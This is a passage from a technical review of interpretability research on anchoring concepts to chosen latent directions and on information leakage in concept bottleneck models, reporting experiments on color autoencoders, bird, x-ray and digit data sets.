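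The larger problem is that the study doesn't score labeled and unlabeled factors separately. If labels raised the scores of two of the five dSprites factors by 0.25 each and left the other three alone, the average would rise by 0.10. It would rise by the same amount if every factor improved by 0.10, and only this second outcome would support the view that labels organize the rest. The researchers acknowledge the difficulty, calling the separation of a few factors from the others an interesting extension, but they don't see how to adapt the existing scores to it. They also describe earlier semi-supervised methods, including those of Kingma and Cheung, as separating the labeled factors from others that remain entangled. They advise labeling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors accurately, which would make little sense if two labeled factors reliably organized the rest.

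*An Improved Semi-Supervised VAE for Learning Disentangled Representations* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extended the method in a way that could help the unlabeled part. As in Kingma and colleagues' model, the decoder receives the true labels whenever an image has them, along with a nuisance part for everything the labels don't capture. If the labels give the decoder an object's correct size, it depends less on the nuisance part for that information. With labels on 1% to 2.5% of the images in three synthetic data sets, the change improved results in most comparisons. But the paper's two main measures were the mutual information gap and the distance between inferred and true labels, and neither isolates the effect on the nuisance part.

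These experiments are good evidence that a few labeled *images* are enough, but they provide much less evidence about whether a few labeled *concepts* are.

### Pinning one concept to a direction

Fraser and Wielopolski tested the second question more directly, in a paper posted in December 2025 and presented at an ICLR workshop in 2026. They start from the premise that only a few concepts in a large model matter for safety. For example, researchers have recovered millions of features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, of which a small subset relate to safety. If developers could reserve a known place for the safety-related concepts, they wouldn't have to search for them after training, and the model could still learn any arrangement of the other concepts.

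They used their small color autoencoder with four latent dimensions, whose input is a color's red, green and blue values. Training combines several ingredients.

The network first divides each latent vector by its length, $\hat z = z / \lVert z \rVert$, which places every color on a sphere of radius 1. Colors then differ only in direction, and the cosine of the angle between two colors measures their similarity. The surface of a sphere in four dimensions has three dimensions, the minimum needed for a three-dimensional set of colors.

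A separation penalty keeps the colors from bunching up. For a batch of $B = 64$ colors it is

$$\Omega_{\text{separate}} = \frac{1}{B(B-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} (\hat z_i \cdot \hat z_j)^{100}.$$

The exponent makes this penalty extremely short-range. Two colors 26 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.9 and a penalty of $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. At 8 degrees, the cosine is 0.99 and the penalty is 0.37, nearly 14,000 times as large. In this form, the term keeps colors from nearly overlapping but has almost no effect on which colors are neighbors. Because 100 is even, the formula also penalizes exact opposites, whose cosine is −1. Fraser's notebook for one of the runs, *Experiment 2.5.1* (2025), switches on a "shift" option that the published formula lacks, so the actual values may have differed.

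The remaining terms deal with particular concepts. If red's assigned direction is $(1,0,0,0)$, they reduce to simple expressions:

| Term | Penalty | Samples it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | $1 - \hat z_1$ | labeled red |
| Subspace | $\hat z_3^2 + \hat z_4^2$ | labeled vibrant |
| Anti-anchor | $\max(0, -\hat z_1)$ | all |
| Anti-subspace | $\hat z_1^2$ | all |

The anchor term pulls red toward its direction. The optional subspace term doesn't specify where vibrant colors go within the first two dimensions. The two repulsive terms push other colors out of the red dimension, and the researchers used them only when they wanted to delete that dimension afterwards.

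These terms partly conflict because the anti-subspace term pushes even red off the dimension that the anchor term pulls it onto. Fraser and Wielopolski therefore changed the weights during training. In the runs with repulsion, the anti-subspace weight starts high and falls close to zero by the halfway point, while the anchor term dominates from about step 200 of 1,500. They tuned these schedules by hand while watching the latent space develop, and could not find fixed weights that worked well in any of the experiments.

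### How sparse the labels were

The headline figure is about 83 red labels in 96,064 training samples, or 0.09%. Those samples are repeated draws from a grid of only 512 colors, so each color appeared about 188 times. Eighty-three labels are therefore few relative to the number of draws, but not to the number of distinct colors. The abstract in the workshop proceedings rightly restricts the claim to "our setting".

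The labels were also deliberately noisy. At each draw, a color received the red label with probability

$$p_{\text{red}} = 0.08\,\big[\, r\,(1 - g/2 - b/2)\,\big]^8,$$

where $r$, $g$ and $b$ run from 0 to 1. Pure red got the label 8% of the time and a mid-orange would get it 0.8% of the time. Summed over the grid, this formula predicts about 86 labels per run, close to the number reported, of which only about 15 fall on pure red. The rest go to nearby shades, including about three to the two grid colors closest to orange. The anchor therefore sometimes pulled directly on red's neighbors, and orange isn't a fully unlabeled concept in these experiments. Cyan, green and blue are, since their label probability is zero.

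### Where the other colors went

Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks per experiment from different random seeds. They kept the runs that no other run beat on reconstruction, placement of the anchored concepts and selectivity together, and reported the most selective one. *Selectivity* is the $R^2$ between the error that an intervention causes for each color and a power of that color's similarity to red. A high value means the intervention causes error in proportion to how red each color is.

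One intervention projects out the red direction while the network runs. In the network with both red and vibrant colors anchored, this raised the mean squared error for red from 0.00 to 0.28 and left lime, cyan and purple at 0.00. If the decoder turned red into middle gray, the error would be 0.25. The researchers call this a theoretical bound, but it is the error expected under that assumption, and the measured error is slightly higher. Selectivity was 0.99 in the reported network and 0.95 ± 0.02 across all 60, so picking the best run made little difference here.

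The other intervention, ablating dimension 1 (the red axis), raised the error by 0.33 for red and by 0.34 for cyan, even though cyan had no label and was never explicitly assigned to that axis.

The single-anchor run, which has no constraint on vibrant colors, is the best test of how one labeled concept affects the others. Its results appear in *Experiment 2.5.1*. The last column of the table comes from *Experiment 2.9.1* (2025), the notebook for the network with repulsion.

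| Color | Hue distance from red | Added error, red projected out | Added error, dimension 1 zeroed | Added error, dimension 1 zeroed, network with repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0° | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Orange | 30° | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Yellow | 60° | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Lime | 90° | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Green | 120° | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Teal | 150° | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
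| Cyan | 180° | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The other half of the color wheel, from azure through purple to pink, gives nearly the same numbers in reverse. Selectivity for projection averaged 0.92 ± 0.03 over the 60 runs and reached 0.98 in the best run, so the method doesn't depend on the color-wheel constraint.

The column for zeroing dimension 1 without repulsion is close to symmetric about lime. Orange and teal degrade equally, and so do yellow and green. One would expect this if the unlabeled hues had lined up in order along the red axis, with red at one end, cyan at the other, and lime and purple in the middle, where the dimension is near zero. The symmetry is good evidence that the unlabeled colors were ordered relative to the anchored one, at least in the selected network, but it doesn't show whether the anchor or the color data produced that order.

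The projection results give a rough estimate of how far other colors are from red in the latent space. Projecting out red removes a component of length $\cos\theta$ from a color at angle $\theta$ to red. If the decoder is approximately linear, the output changes in proportion, so the squared error grows as $\cos^2\theta$. Orange has 51% of red's added error, which would put it about 44 degrees from red. Yellow, with 17%, would be at about 65 degrees.

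### Why cyan survives one intervention and not the other

Cyan appears to be safe when the researchers project out red, because the projection in the appendix and the code acts only on colors within 90 degrees of red, and cyan is on the negative side of the axis. The formula in the body of the paper removes the red component whatever its sign, which would damage cyan as well. Another of Fraser's notebooks, *Experiment 2.8* (2025), notes that deletion affects entire dimensions, "not just the positive direction".

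The network used the red axis for cyan because nothing discouraged it, as the researchers explain in their summary, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* (2026). It also had only four latent dimensions on a sphere, so the colors needed the whole surface, and leaving half of the red axis empty would have wasted space. The anchor determined what one end of dimension 1 meant, and unlabeled colors filled the other end. Reading dimension 1 as "redness" is therefore correct for positive values but misses that negative values mean cyan.

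A related experiment confined vibrant colors to the first two dimensions without anchoring any single color. Zeroing both dimensions raised the error for every hue tested, by 0.16 to 0.33, but the error for black, gray and white stayed at 0.00. The model had encoded the grays in the other two dimensions, although no label or penalty required it to. This division is cleaner than the one between red and cyan, probably partly because the labels covered all hues, so no vibrant color was left to share those dimensions with the grays.

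### Reserving the axis

Fraser and Wielopolski added the two repulsive terms to make deletion selective. They also gave the network a fifth latent dimension and a second hidden layer in both the encoder and the decoder. In the best run, zeroing dimension 1 raised red's error by 0.34 and did not raise cyan's. Orange and pink still lost some accuracy, as expected if they are partly red.

This network did well, but others trained the same way did not. Selectivity for deletion was 0.86 ± 0.15 across the 60 runs, compared with 0.95 ± 0.02 for projection in the four-dimensional network. In the worst run selectivity was 0.06, so the damage was almost unrelated to similarity to red. Someone who trained a single network could easily get a much less selective deletion than the published one. Finding the best run also required measuring the damage across the whole range of colors, so a developer with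 labels for only one concept could not rank the runs this way.

The wider spread may not be due to repulsion, because the two sets of networks also differ in depth, width, number of latent dimensions and type of intervention. The researchers attribute it to the normalization step. Deletion happens before normalization, which stretches whatever is left of a red vector back to length 1. For example, if the encoder gives red the values $(5, 0.1, -0.05, 0.02, 0)$, zeroing the first number leaves a tiny remnant, which normalization turns into roughly $(0, 0.88, -0.44, 0.18, 0)$. The decoder then outputs whichever color lies in that direction. Training provides no incentive to control the remnant, so the result can vary from seed to seed. If the direction were random, red's expected error would be 1/3, close to the observed 0.34.

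The paper suggested replacing the deleted component with an optimized constant. In a July 2026 update on the funding site Manifund, Fraser reports that a similar change solved the problem. When deleting a concept, the developer also defines a target for the network to redirect it to. The update includes no figures. If the result holds, the variation came more from how the researchers deleted red than from how training had arranged the colors.

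### Anchors as attractors

*Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* (2025), an earlier post from the same project, proposes the hypothesis behind this work, that anchored concepts might "act as attractors that organize related concepts in meaningful ways". In the experiment that prompted it, pure red received its label half of the time, and a separate term held vibrant colors near a plane. The other primary and secondary colors spread around red at regular intervals and formed a color wheel.

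The constraints guaranteed the ring in that picture, because points that lie both on a sphere and in a plane through its center must lie on a circle. They left open the order and spacing of the colors around it. The later single-anchor run is stronger evidence because it did not constrain colors to a plane, and the hues still came out in order along the red axis.

The researchers concede that color may be unusually well suited to the method. It has only three dimensions, and everyone agrees on which colors are similar. Similarity between concepts in language is less obvious, their meaning depends on context, and people disagree about labels for something like deception. The color networks had a few hundred parameters, and forcing concepts into chosen places might make a larger model worse at its task. With many anchors, the competing loss terms could also become hard to optimize.

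They also caution that removing a dimension may leave traces elsewhere in the network. For example, if an encoder produces unusually short vectors for certain inputs before normalization, an attacker could work out which concept is missing and perhaps try to restore it. Fraser has since anchored red in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, but had not yet tried to remove it as of the latest results on the funding page.

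## The view that supervised dimensions carry hidden information

In the color network with red anchored, the red dimension also encoded cyan at the opposite end of the axis. Anyone who plotted the negative values would have noticed this. People who hold the third view worry about extra information that is harder to notice, inside the range of values that everyone reads as a plain "yes".

### One concept, two species

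A concept bottleneck model outputs a number between 0 and 1 for "black wing", and people usually read anything above 0.5 as a yes. The final predictor $f$ receives the exact number, so it can treat 0.91 and 0.97 differently.

Suppose two equally common species both have black wings and share every other labeled attribute. From the true labels alone, $f$ could only guess between them. If the concept network $g$ outputs 0.91 for black wings on the first species and 0.97 on the second, its concept accuracy is still 100%, but $f$ can separate the species perfectly with a cutoff at 0.94.

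Joint training rewards using the concept score to separate the species. The usual concept loss for a correct "yes" with score $s$ is $-\ln s$, which is 0.094 at 0.91 and 0.030 at 0.97. Lowering the first species' score from 0.97 to 0.91 therefore raises the average concept loss by about 0.03, while separating the species lowers the task loss by up to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the two losses have equal weight, the largest possible decrease in task loss is about 22 times the increase in concept loss. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues gave the concept loss a weight of only 0.01 for bird photographs, which raises that ratio to more than 2,000.

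The arrangement fails when someone intervenes. If an ornithologist confirms that the wing is black and sets the score to 1, $f$ assigns the bird to the second species, whichever of the two it belongs to. Accuracy on these two species falls from 100% to 50%, even though the ornithologist supplied a true fact.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which a network recommends cancer treatments from biopsy images, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy concepts don't cover, so training may cause the tumor-grade score to encode signs of spread as well. A clinician who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the network's estimate of spread too.

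### Predicted concepts that beat the true ones

Margeloiu and colleagues looked for hidden information by training x-ray models with only one of the ten clinical concepts in the bottleneck at a time. They compared these models with a "concept oracle", which predicts the arthritis grade from the concept's true value.

| Model | Lowest error with one concept (RMSE) | Highest error with one concept | Error with all ten |
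|---|---|---|---|
| Concept oracle | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The jointly trained models did almost as well with one concept as with ten, and it hardly mattered which concept they had. The true value of the tenth concept was among the least useful, with an error of 0.80, but the joint model built on that concept had the lowest error of the ten. That model's single unit had a clinical name but seems to have worked mostly as an estimate of the arthritis grade.

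Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent and sequential training avoid the problem because $g$ is trained without the grades, but their figures leave some room for doubt. Even without joint training, the predicted sixth concept was more useful than the true one. The oracle's error was 0.70, compared with 0.65 for the independent model and 0.61 for the sequential model, with standard deviations below 0.01.

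They also drew saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influences an output. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg. This happened with both joint and independent training, so the task loss can't be the whole explanation. The labels may also contribute, because every photograph of a species in this data set has the same concept labels, so a network can predict wing pattern from anything that identifies the species. The researchers acknowledge that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks, and these maps are weaker evidence than the one-concept errors.

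Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed more directly that leakage does not require joint training. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained $g$ on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then froze $g$ and trained $f$ to tell odd digits from even using only the two scores. Both true labels are "no" for every image, so they are useless for this task, yet the network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

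This works because a concept score depends on how far an image lies from $g$'s boundary for the concept, and some digits look more like a 4 than others. The "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most. A classifier given only this position can predict whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Concept scores can carry hidden information even when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random planes through the space of images and defined each concept by which side of a plane an image fell on. With ten concepts, the yes-or-no values predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 73.3% accuracy, and the scores did so with 82.7%. With 100 concepts, the accuracies were 78.3% and 92.4%, compared with 99% from the raw pixels. High task accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a set of concepts is relevant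 to the task.

In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent concepts, each true half of the time, and the task was to predict whether at least two were true. Someone who knows only the first two concepts can answer with certainty when they agree but has to guess when they differ, so their accuracy is at most 75%. A jointly trained bottleneck with only those two concepts exceeded 90%. Mahinpei and colleagues then measured how well each of the bottleneck's two concept scores predicted the missing concept, using the AUC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. The AUC was about 0.75 for both scores, where 0.5 would mean no information.

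Adding an unlabeled unit did not prevent leakage. Both labeled scores still predicted the unlabeled concept, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. The added unit encoded that concept in only some runs, which fits the view that labels leave the rest of the representation undetermined. Some leakage remained even with labels for all three concepts, as each score predicted the other two with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67.

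### Leakage in bits

Parisini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage, which Espinosa Zarlenga writes as inequalities. Let $c_i$ be the true label of concept $i$, $\hat c_i$ its learned representation and $y$ the task label. *Concepts-task leakage* means that

$$I(\hat c_i; y) > I(c_i; y),$$

and *inter-concept leakage* means that

$$I(\hat c_i; c_j) > I(c_i; c_j), \qquad i \neq j.$$

For the two black-winged species, the true label carries zero bits about the species and the score carries one bit, so the concepts-task leakage is one bit. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) describes concepts-task leakage as potentially useful and inter-concept leakage as always undesirable.

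The two kinds can overlap. Suppose the task asks whether at least one of two independent concepts is true, and each is true half the time. The first concept's label carries 0.31 bits about the answer. If the first concept's score also reveals the answer, it carries 0.81 bits, so half a bit has leaked. The two concepts determine the answer completely, so this half bit is information about the second concept. Parisini and colleagues trained networks on a task of this form. With a concept weight of 0.01, the first concept's scores were distributed more like the task labels than like the concept's own labels, so leakage can occur even with a complete set of concepts.

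Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, take all the concepts together and measure what the scores add to the true labels:

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

They estimate this with two classifiers, one that predicts $y$ from the true concepts alone and one that also uses the scores. If the average log loss on new data is 0.5 bits for the first and 0.2 bits for the second, the estimated leakage is 0.3 bits. The classifiers' probabilities need to be well calibrated, so the researchers rescale them first. On synthetic data with 30 known levels of leakage, the estimates mostly rose and fell with the true leakage, and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, was the most reliable classifier. A few estimates were negative, although the true leakage cannot be.

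This measure is zero for the two-concept task above, because the true concepts already determine the answer. Detecting that leak requires the inter-concept measure, which the same method can estimate with one classifier that predicts $c_j$ from $c_i$ and another that also receives $\hat c_i$.

Parisini and colleagues' scores average the excess information over concepts for task leakage and over pairs of concepts for inter-concept leakage. Subtracting one quantity of information from another has a drawback, which follows from the chain rule:

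$$I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y) = I(y; \hat c_i \mid c_i) - I(y; c_i \mid \hat c_i).$$

The last term is the information the network loses by predicting the concept imperfectly. A network that loses 0.2 bits this way and leaks 0.2 bits would score zero.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a cruder definition that needs no entropy estimates. It defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. By this definition, the digit network above leaked 19 percentage points. The definition misses leakage that only compensates for mistakes elsewhere.

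### Why the concept loss doesn't prevent leakage

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the hidden information results from the training objective. The concept loss pushes $z_j$ to contain everything about concept $c_j$, which makes it a *sufficient* representation of the concept. But the loss does not require $z_j$ to be *minimal*, meaning that it contains nothing else. The dimension could even encode the entire image with a perfect concept loss.

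To remedy this, they penalize $I(z_j; x \mid c_j)$, the information that $z_j$ contains about the image beyond its concept. For a yes-or-no concept, they penalize the squared distance of $z_j$ from a target, $+3$ when the concept is present and $-3$ when it is absent, and add random noise with variance 1 to $z_j$. This scale is the logit of the score, so scores of 0.91 and 0.97 become 2.31 and 3.48. The noise alone would reduce the accuracy of separating the two black-winged species from 100% to about 72%, and the penalty also pulls the two values closer together.

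To test this, they withheld the labels for some factors in five image data sets. They then measured what share of the uncertainty about each of these factors the labeled dimensions removed, beyond what the true concept labels removed.

| Data set | Leakage: no penalty | Weak penalty | Strong penalty | Task accuracy: no penalty | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (robot arm) | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
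| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

The argument holds up well on the first two data sets, where the penalty removes the unlabeled factors completely. On CIFAR-10, the strong penalty barely reduces the leakage but lowers accuracy by three points. The researchers concede that complete removal is hard on such varied images.

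The Shapes3D row also shows that the leakage figure can miss information, because it covers only floor and wall color. The task is to name the object's shape, which the labeled concepts hardly predict, as the 30.1% in the last column suggests. With the weak penalty, the network still named every shape correctly, so its supposedly clean dimensions must have encoded the shape itself.

### Which unlabeled concepts leak

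None of these studies ranks unlabeled concepts by how readily they leak, though a few comparisons are suggestive. A concept seems especially likely to leak if the task needs it but the labels omit it. In Mahinpei and colleagues' three-concept experiment, the other scores revealed more about the third concept when it had no label than when it had its own labeled unit.

Usefulness to the task can't fully explain which information leaks into the labeled dimensions. Almudévar and colleagues also withheld labels for factors they classed as irrelevant. In Shapes3D, the labeled dimensions removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the viewing angle, slightly more than for the wall and floor colors, two factors classed as relevant. On the robot-arm images, the irrelevant factor leaked much less than the relevant one (7.4% against 28.1%). Irrelevant information may leak because, as the digit experiment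 suggests, a property that makes an image look more or less like a typical "yes" will shift the score whether or not the task requires it. Factors that change the whole image probably leak more easily for this reason, but nobody has tested this systematically.

Parisini and colleagues find that leakage increases when a model's concept representations have too much capacity, its concept set is incomplete, its final predictor has the wrong form, or its concept loss is weak.

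### Does the network use what leaks?

Leaked information matters less if the final predictor does not use it. Parisini and colleagues report that their scores strongly predict how well models respond to interventions. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, shows where the scores can mislead.

The benchmark has pictures of two types of cartoon robots, and its concepts are their body parts. Because the researchers wrote the rule that links body parts to types, they know exactly what a concept set lacks. In the most relevant experiment, the labels cover only the six foot shapes in the training pictures, while the test pictures contain ten. The rule depends on whether a foot is pointy or flat, but the labels can't represent this for the other four shapes.

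They compared a standard concept bottleneck with three alternatives. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector instead of a single score, and ProbCBM uses a probability distribution over vectors. The energy-based ECBM predicts the robot's type directly from the image and switches to its concepts only when someone intervenes.

Besides measuring leakage, the researchers replaced each model's concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model predicts for the robot, so a drop in accuracy means the model had relied on something other than those yes-or-no predictions.

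| Model | Concepts-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage | Accuracy change, own answers | Accuracy change, true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0% | +27.7% |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0% | +9.3% |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7% | −6.7% |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0% | +3.5% |

The accuracy changes are for the robots on which the researchers intervened. ECBM has almost no leakage because its predictions bypass the concepts, so training does little to push extra information into them. A model with a large side channel could therefore get an excellent leakage score while hardly using its concepts. The standard bottleneck's concept scores do contain extra information, but its final predictor learned from true yes-or-no labels, and rounding the scores changed nothing. The leakage measures describe what the concept scores contain, not what the model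 uses. The leakage figures come from a single training run per model, so the small differences between them may not mean much.

A network can also encode an unlabeled concept without benefiting from it, as the CEM did. Using only the embeddings of the foot concepts, a probe trained on robots with the four new foot shapes distinguished pointy feet from flat ones with at least 99% accuracy. A probe trained on the six familiar shapes was between 30% and 90% accurate on the new ones. The embeddings contained the information, but in a form that a predictor trained on the familiar shapes couldn't reliably use.

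Leakage did much more damage when a program supplied the concept labels. The researchers trained a label-free bottleneck, which takes its concept labels from CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. When they corrected every concept on photographs of 25 bird species, this bottleneck's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 44.5%, while the accuracy of a bottleneck with human labels rose from 39.6% to 70.6%. These bird results come from one run.

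In a more drastic test, Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, shuffled the concept labels among the training images and retrained. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, so a model that predicts through the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. A bottleneck with binary concepts scored 1.0%, and one that models correlations between concepts scored 5.0%. The label-free bottleneck scored 65.3%, about the same as with its real labels. Its 892 continuous concept scores are evidently enough to identify the class, whatever they are supposed to mean.

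Park also measured each model's accuracy with its own concept predictions and with all the true concepts revealed. The binary bottleneck improved from 62.0% to 75.1% on CIFAR-100, while the label-free model became much worse. In a related experiment on CIFAR-10, the label-free model's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.8% after Park revealed 50 of the 143 concepts.

The shuffled-label test is probably the cleanest of these because it doesn't feed the final predictor unusual values. But it measures what a design can do when its concepts are useless, and a network with good labels may rely on leakage much less.

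### The price of other remedies

The simplest remedy is to give $f$ only yes-or-no concepts. In Park's experiments, this lowered accuracy only slightly, from 67.5% to 67.3% on birds, from 69.6% to 68.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 39.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100. On Almudévar and colleagues' robot-arm images, however, two designs that pass on binary concepts reached only about 24%, against 99.9% for the standard bottleneck. Bird attributes nearly determine the species, whereas the labeled factors of the robot-arm images carry little information about the object's shape. The accuracy lost is roughly the amount that leakage had contributed.

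Training can also still favor leakage when concepts are binary. Park's binary models average their predictions over many sampled yes-or-no values, so the exact probability still has a small effect. For the two black-winged species, a gap between 0.91 and 0.97 can now reduce task loss by at most about 0.03, down from 0.69, and it adds roughly the same amount of concept loss at equal weights. With a very weak concept loss, training could still favor that gap, or it could produce a network that encodes the species by predicting a concept incorrectly, which would at least show up as a concept error.

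Independent training removes the incentive to hide information in the supervised dimensions, but not the capacity to do so. In Koh and colleagues' bird models, it gave accuracy about four percentage points lower than joint training. Espinosa Zarlenga varied the number of concepts in the bird models and found that this loss grows as concepts are removed. Margeloiu and colleagues' one-concept x-ray models are an extreme example.

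Making the concept dimensions uncorrelated does not work well for removing hidden information. Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, which decorrelates the dimensions and aligns some of them with concepts, and could still predict each of three digit concepts from any of the dimensions. GlanceNets, which Marconato and colleagues proposed in 2022, combine concept labels with a disentangled variational autoencoder and flag inputs unlike those in training. The flag addresses cases such as the digit experiment, where a detector for 4s and 5s receives only other digits. Kalampalikis and colleagues instead restrict the connections so that each class can use only the concepts a designer has linked to it.

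Park's latent-class model suggests that preventing leakage doesn't have to reduce accuracy. It sorts images into unlabeled groups with typical combinations of concepts, such as "black wings and a black body", and uses the groups to improve its concept predictions. The final predictor still receives only binary concepts. The model reached 72.4% accuracy on birds, about five points better than both the standard and the binary bottleneck, and stayed at chance in the shuffled-label test on CIFAR-100. The gain comes from better concept predictions, so the model can't make up for a concept missing from the labels.

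## The view that extra information is needed and can be harmless

Most remedies for leakage reduce accuracy, most of all when the labels omit something the task needs. In a 2026 ICML position paper, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should therefore stop trying to eliminate leakage. On this fourth view, training should instead put the extra information where corrections don't disturb it.

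### What missing concepts cost

A concept set is complete if the input $X$ adds almost nothing about the answer $Y$ once the concepts $C$ are known, so that $I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$. The 112 bird attributes meet this condition because together they fully describe each species. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy changes when most of the concepts are missing.

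| Data set | Labeled concepts | Strict bottleneck | Bottleneck with side channel | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (200 species) | 112 | 71.0% | 73.7% | 71.2% |
| Birds | 22 | 56.5% | 72.1% | 71.4% |
| Animals (50 species) | 85 | 87.5% | 88.2% | 89.2% |
| Animals | 9 | 76.3% | 89.4% | 89.3% |

Losing most of the concepts hardly affected the models with a side channel, but it lowered the strict bottlenecks' scores by 14.5 points on birds and 11.2 on animals. These bottlenecks were trained jointly, so leakage may have made the drop smaller. In the 2026 paper, an independently trained bottleneck with the same 22 bird concepts reached only 47.6%.

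Espinosa Zarlenga expects real concept sets to look like the 22-concept set, because labeling every image is expensive and designers can't foresee every concept a later task will need. Generating labels automatically doesn't solve the problem, since networks built on those labels still tend to be less accurate than opaque ones.

The argument works only if people won't give up much accuracy for interpretability. User studies support this as a general rule, but a hospital that has to justify each decision might still choose the strict model. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete concept set, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems wrong for a strict model with yes-or-no concepts. Its predictions depend only on those concepts, so a user can reconstruct every one, including the mistaken ones, even though the concepts can't explain the correct answer.

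### Two conditions for benign leakage

*Benign leakage* is extra information that makes up for missing concepts without interfering with the labeled ones. The definition splits the representation of each concept, $\hat C_i$, into a part $\bar C_i$ that an intervention overwrites and a residual part $R_i$ that it leaves alone. In a model with a side channel, $\bar C_i$ is the concept's own unit, and all concepts share the side channel as their residual. Write $R$ for all the residual parts together. The two conditions are:

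- *Sufficiency*: the residual contains everything about the answer that the input reveals and the true concepts don't, so $I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$.
- *Localization*: the overwritten part adds as much about the answer, given the rest of the representation, as the true concept adds given the other true concepts. In symbols, $I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$, where $-i$ means all concepts except $i$.

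Suppose there are four equally common species, one for each combination of black or white wings and a hooked or straight beak, and only wing color has a label. Identifying the species takes two bits, one for the wings and one for the beak. Both conditions then require a value of one bit. The table shows three ways a network that always recognizes both features could store them.

| Arrangement | $I(Y;R \mid C)$ | $I(Y;\bar C \mid R)$ | Effect of changing the wing unit |
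|---|---|---|---|
| Beak shape in the side channel | 1 bit | 1 bit | wing color changes, beak shape stays |
| Whole species in the side channel | 1 bit | 0 bits | possibly none |
| Beak shape hidden in the wing score | 0 bits | 2 bits | beak shape is lost |

Only the first arrangement is harmless. The third is what happened with the two black-winged species, whose scores of 0.91 and 0.97 both counted as "yes".

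These conditions describe what the representation contains, not how the final predictor uses it. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that a network can meet both conditions and still ignore corrections, and presents benign leakage as necessary but not sufficient for a network to be both accurate and correctable.

### Training with the true concepts inserted

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second task loss. During training, the network processes the image as usual. The true labels then replace all the predicted concepts, the side channel keeps its values, and the predictor $f$ answers again. For a model with a side channel $r(x)$, the extra loss is

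$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(f(c,\, r(x)),\, y\big)\big].$$

It requires only one more pass through $f$ and increased one model's training time by about 10%. As its weight grows, training approaches the independent training of a strict bottleneck, but with a side channel.

The connection to sufficiency takes one line. If $f$ is flexible enough and the task loss is cross-entropy, the lowest value that the extra loss can reach for a given side channel is

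$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C).$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so minimizing the loss maximizes the information that sufficiency requires. In the four-species example, $H(Y \mid C)$ is one bit. The loss can fall to zero in the first two arrangements, but it stays at one bit in the third because inserting the true wing color erases the information about the beak.

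The loss therefore discourages hiding the beak in the wing score, but not storing the whole species in the side channel. To discourage the latter, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn simpler solutions when several would work equally well. During the second pass, the wing unit always holds the correct wing color, so a predictor that reads it needs only the beak from the side channel. If the predictor ignored the unit, the encoder would have to store wing color a second time, which is more complicated.

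This hypothesis is plausible but unproven, and the difference in complexity may be small. The side channel and the concept units draw on the same image features, so encoding wing color a second time might add very little complexity.

### The experiment with 22 bird concepts

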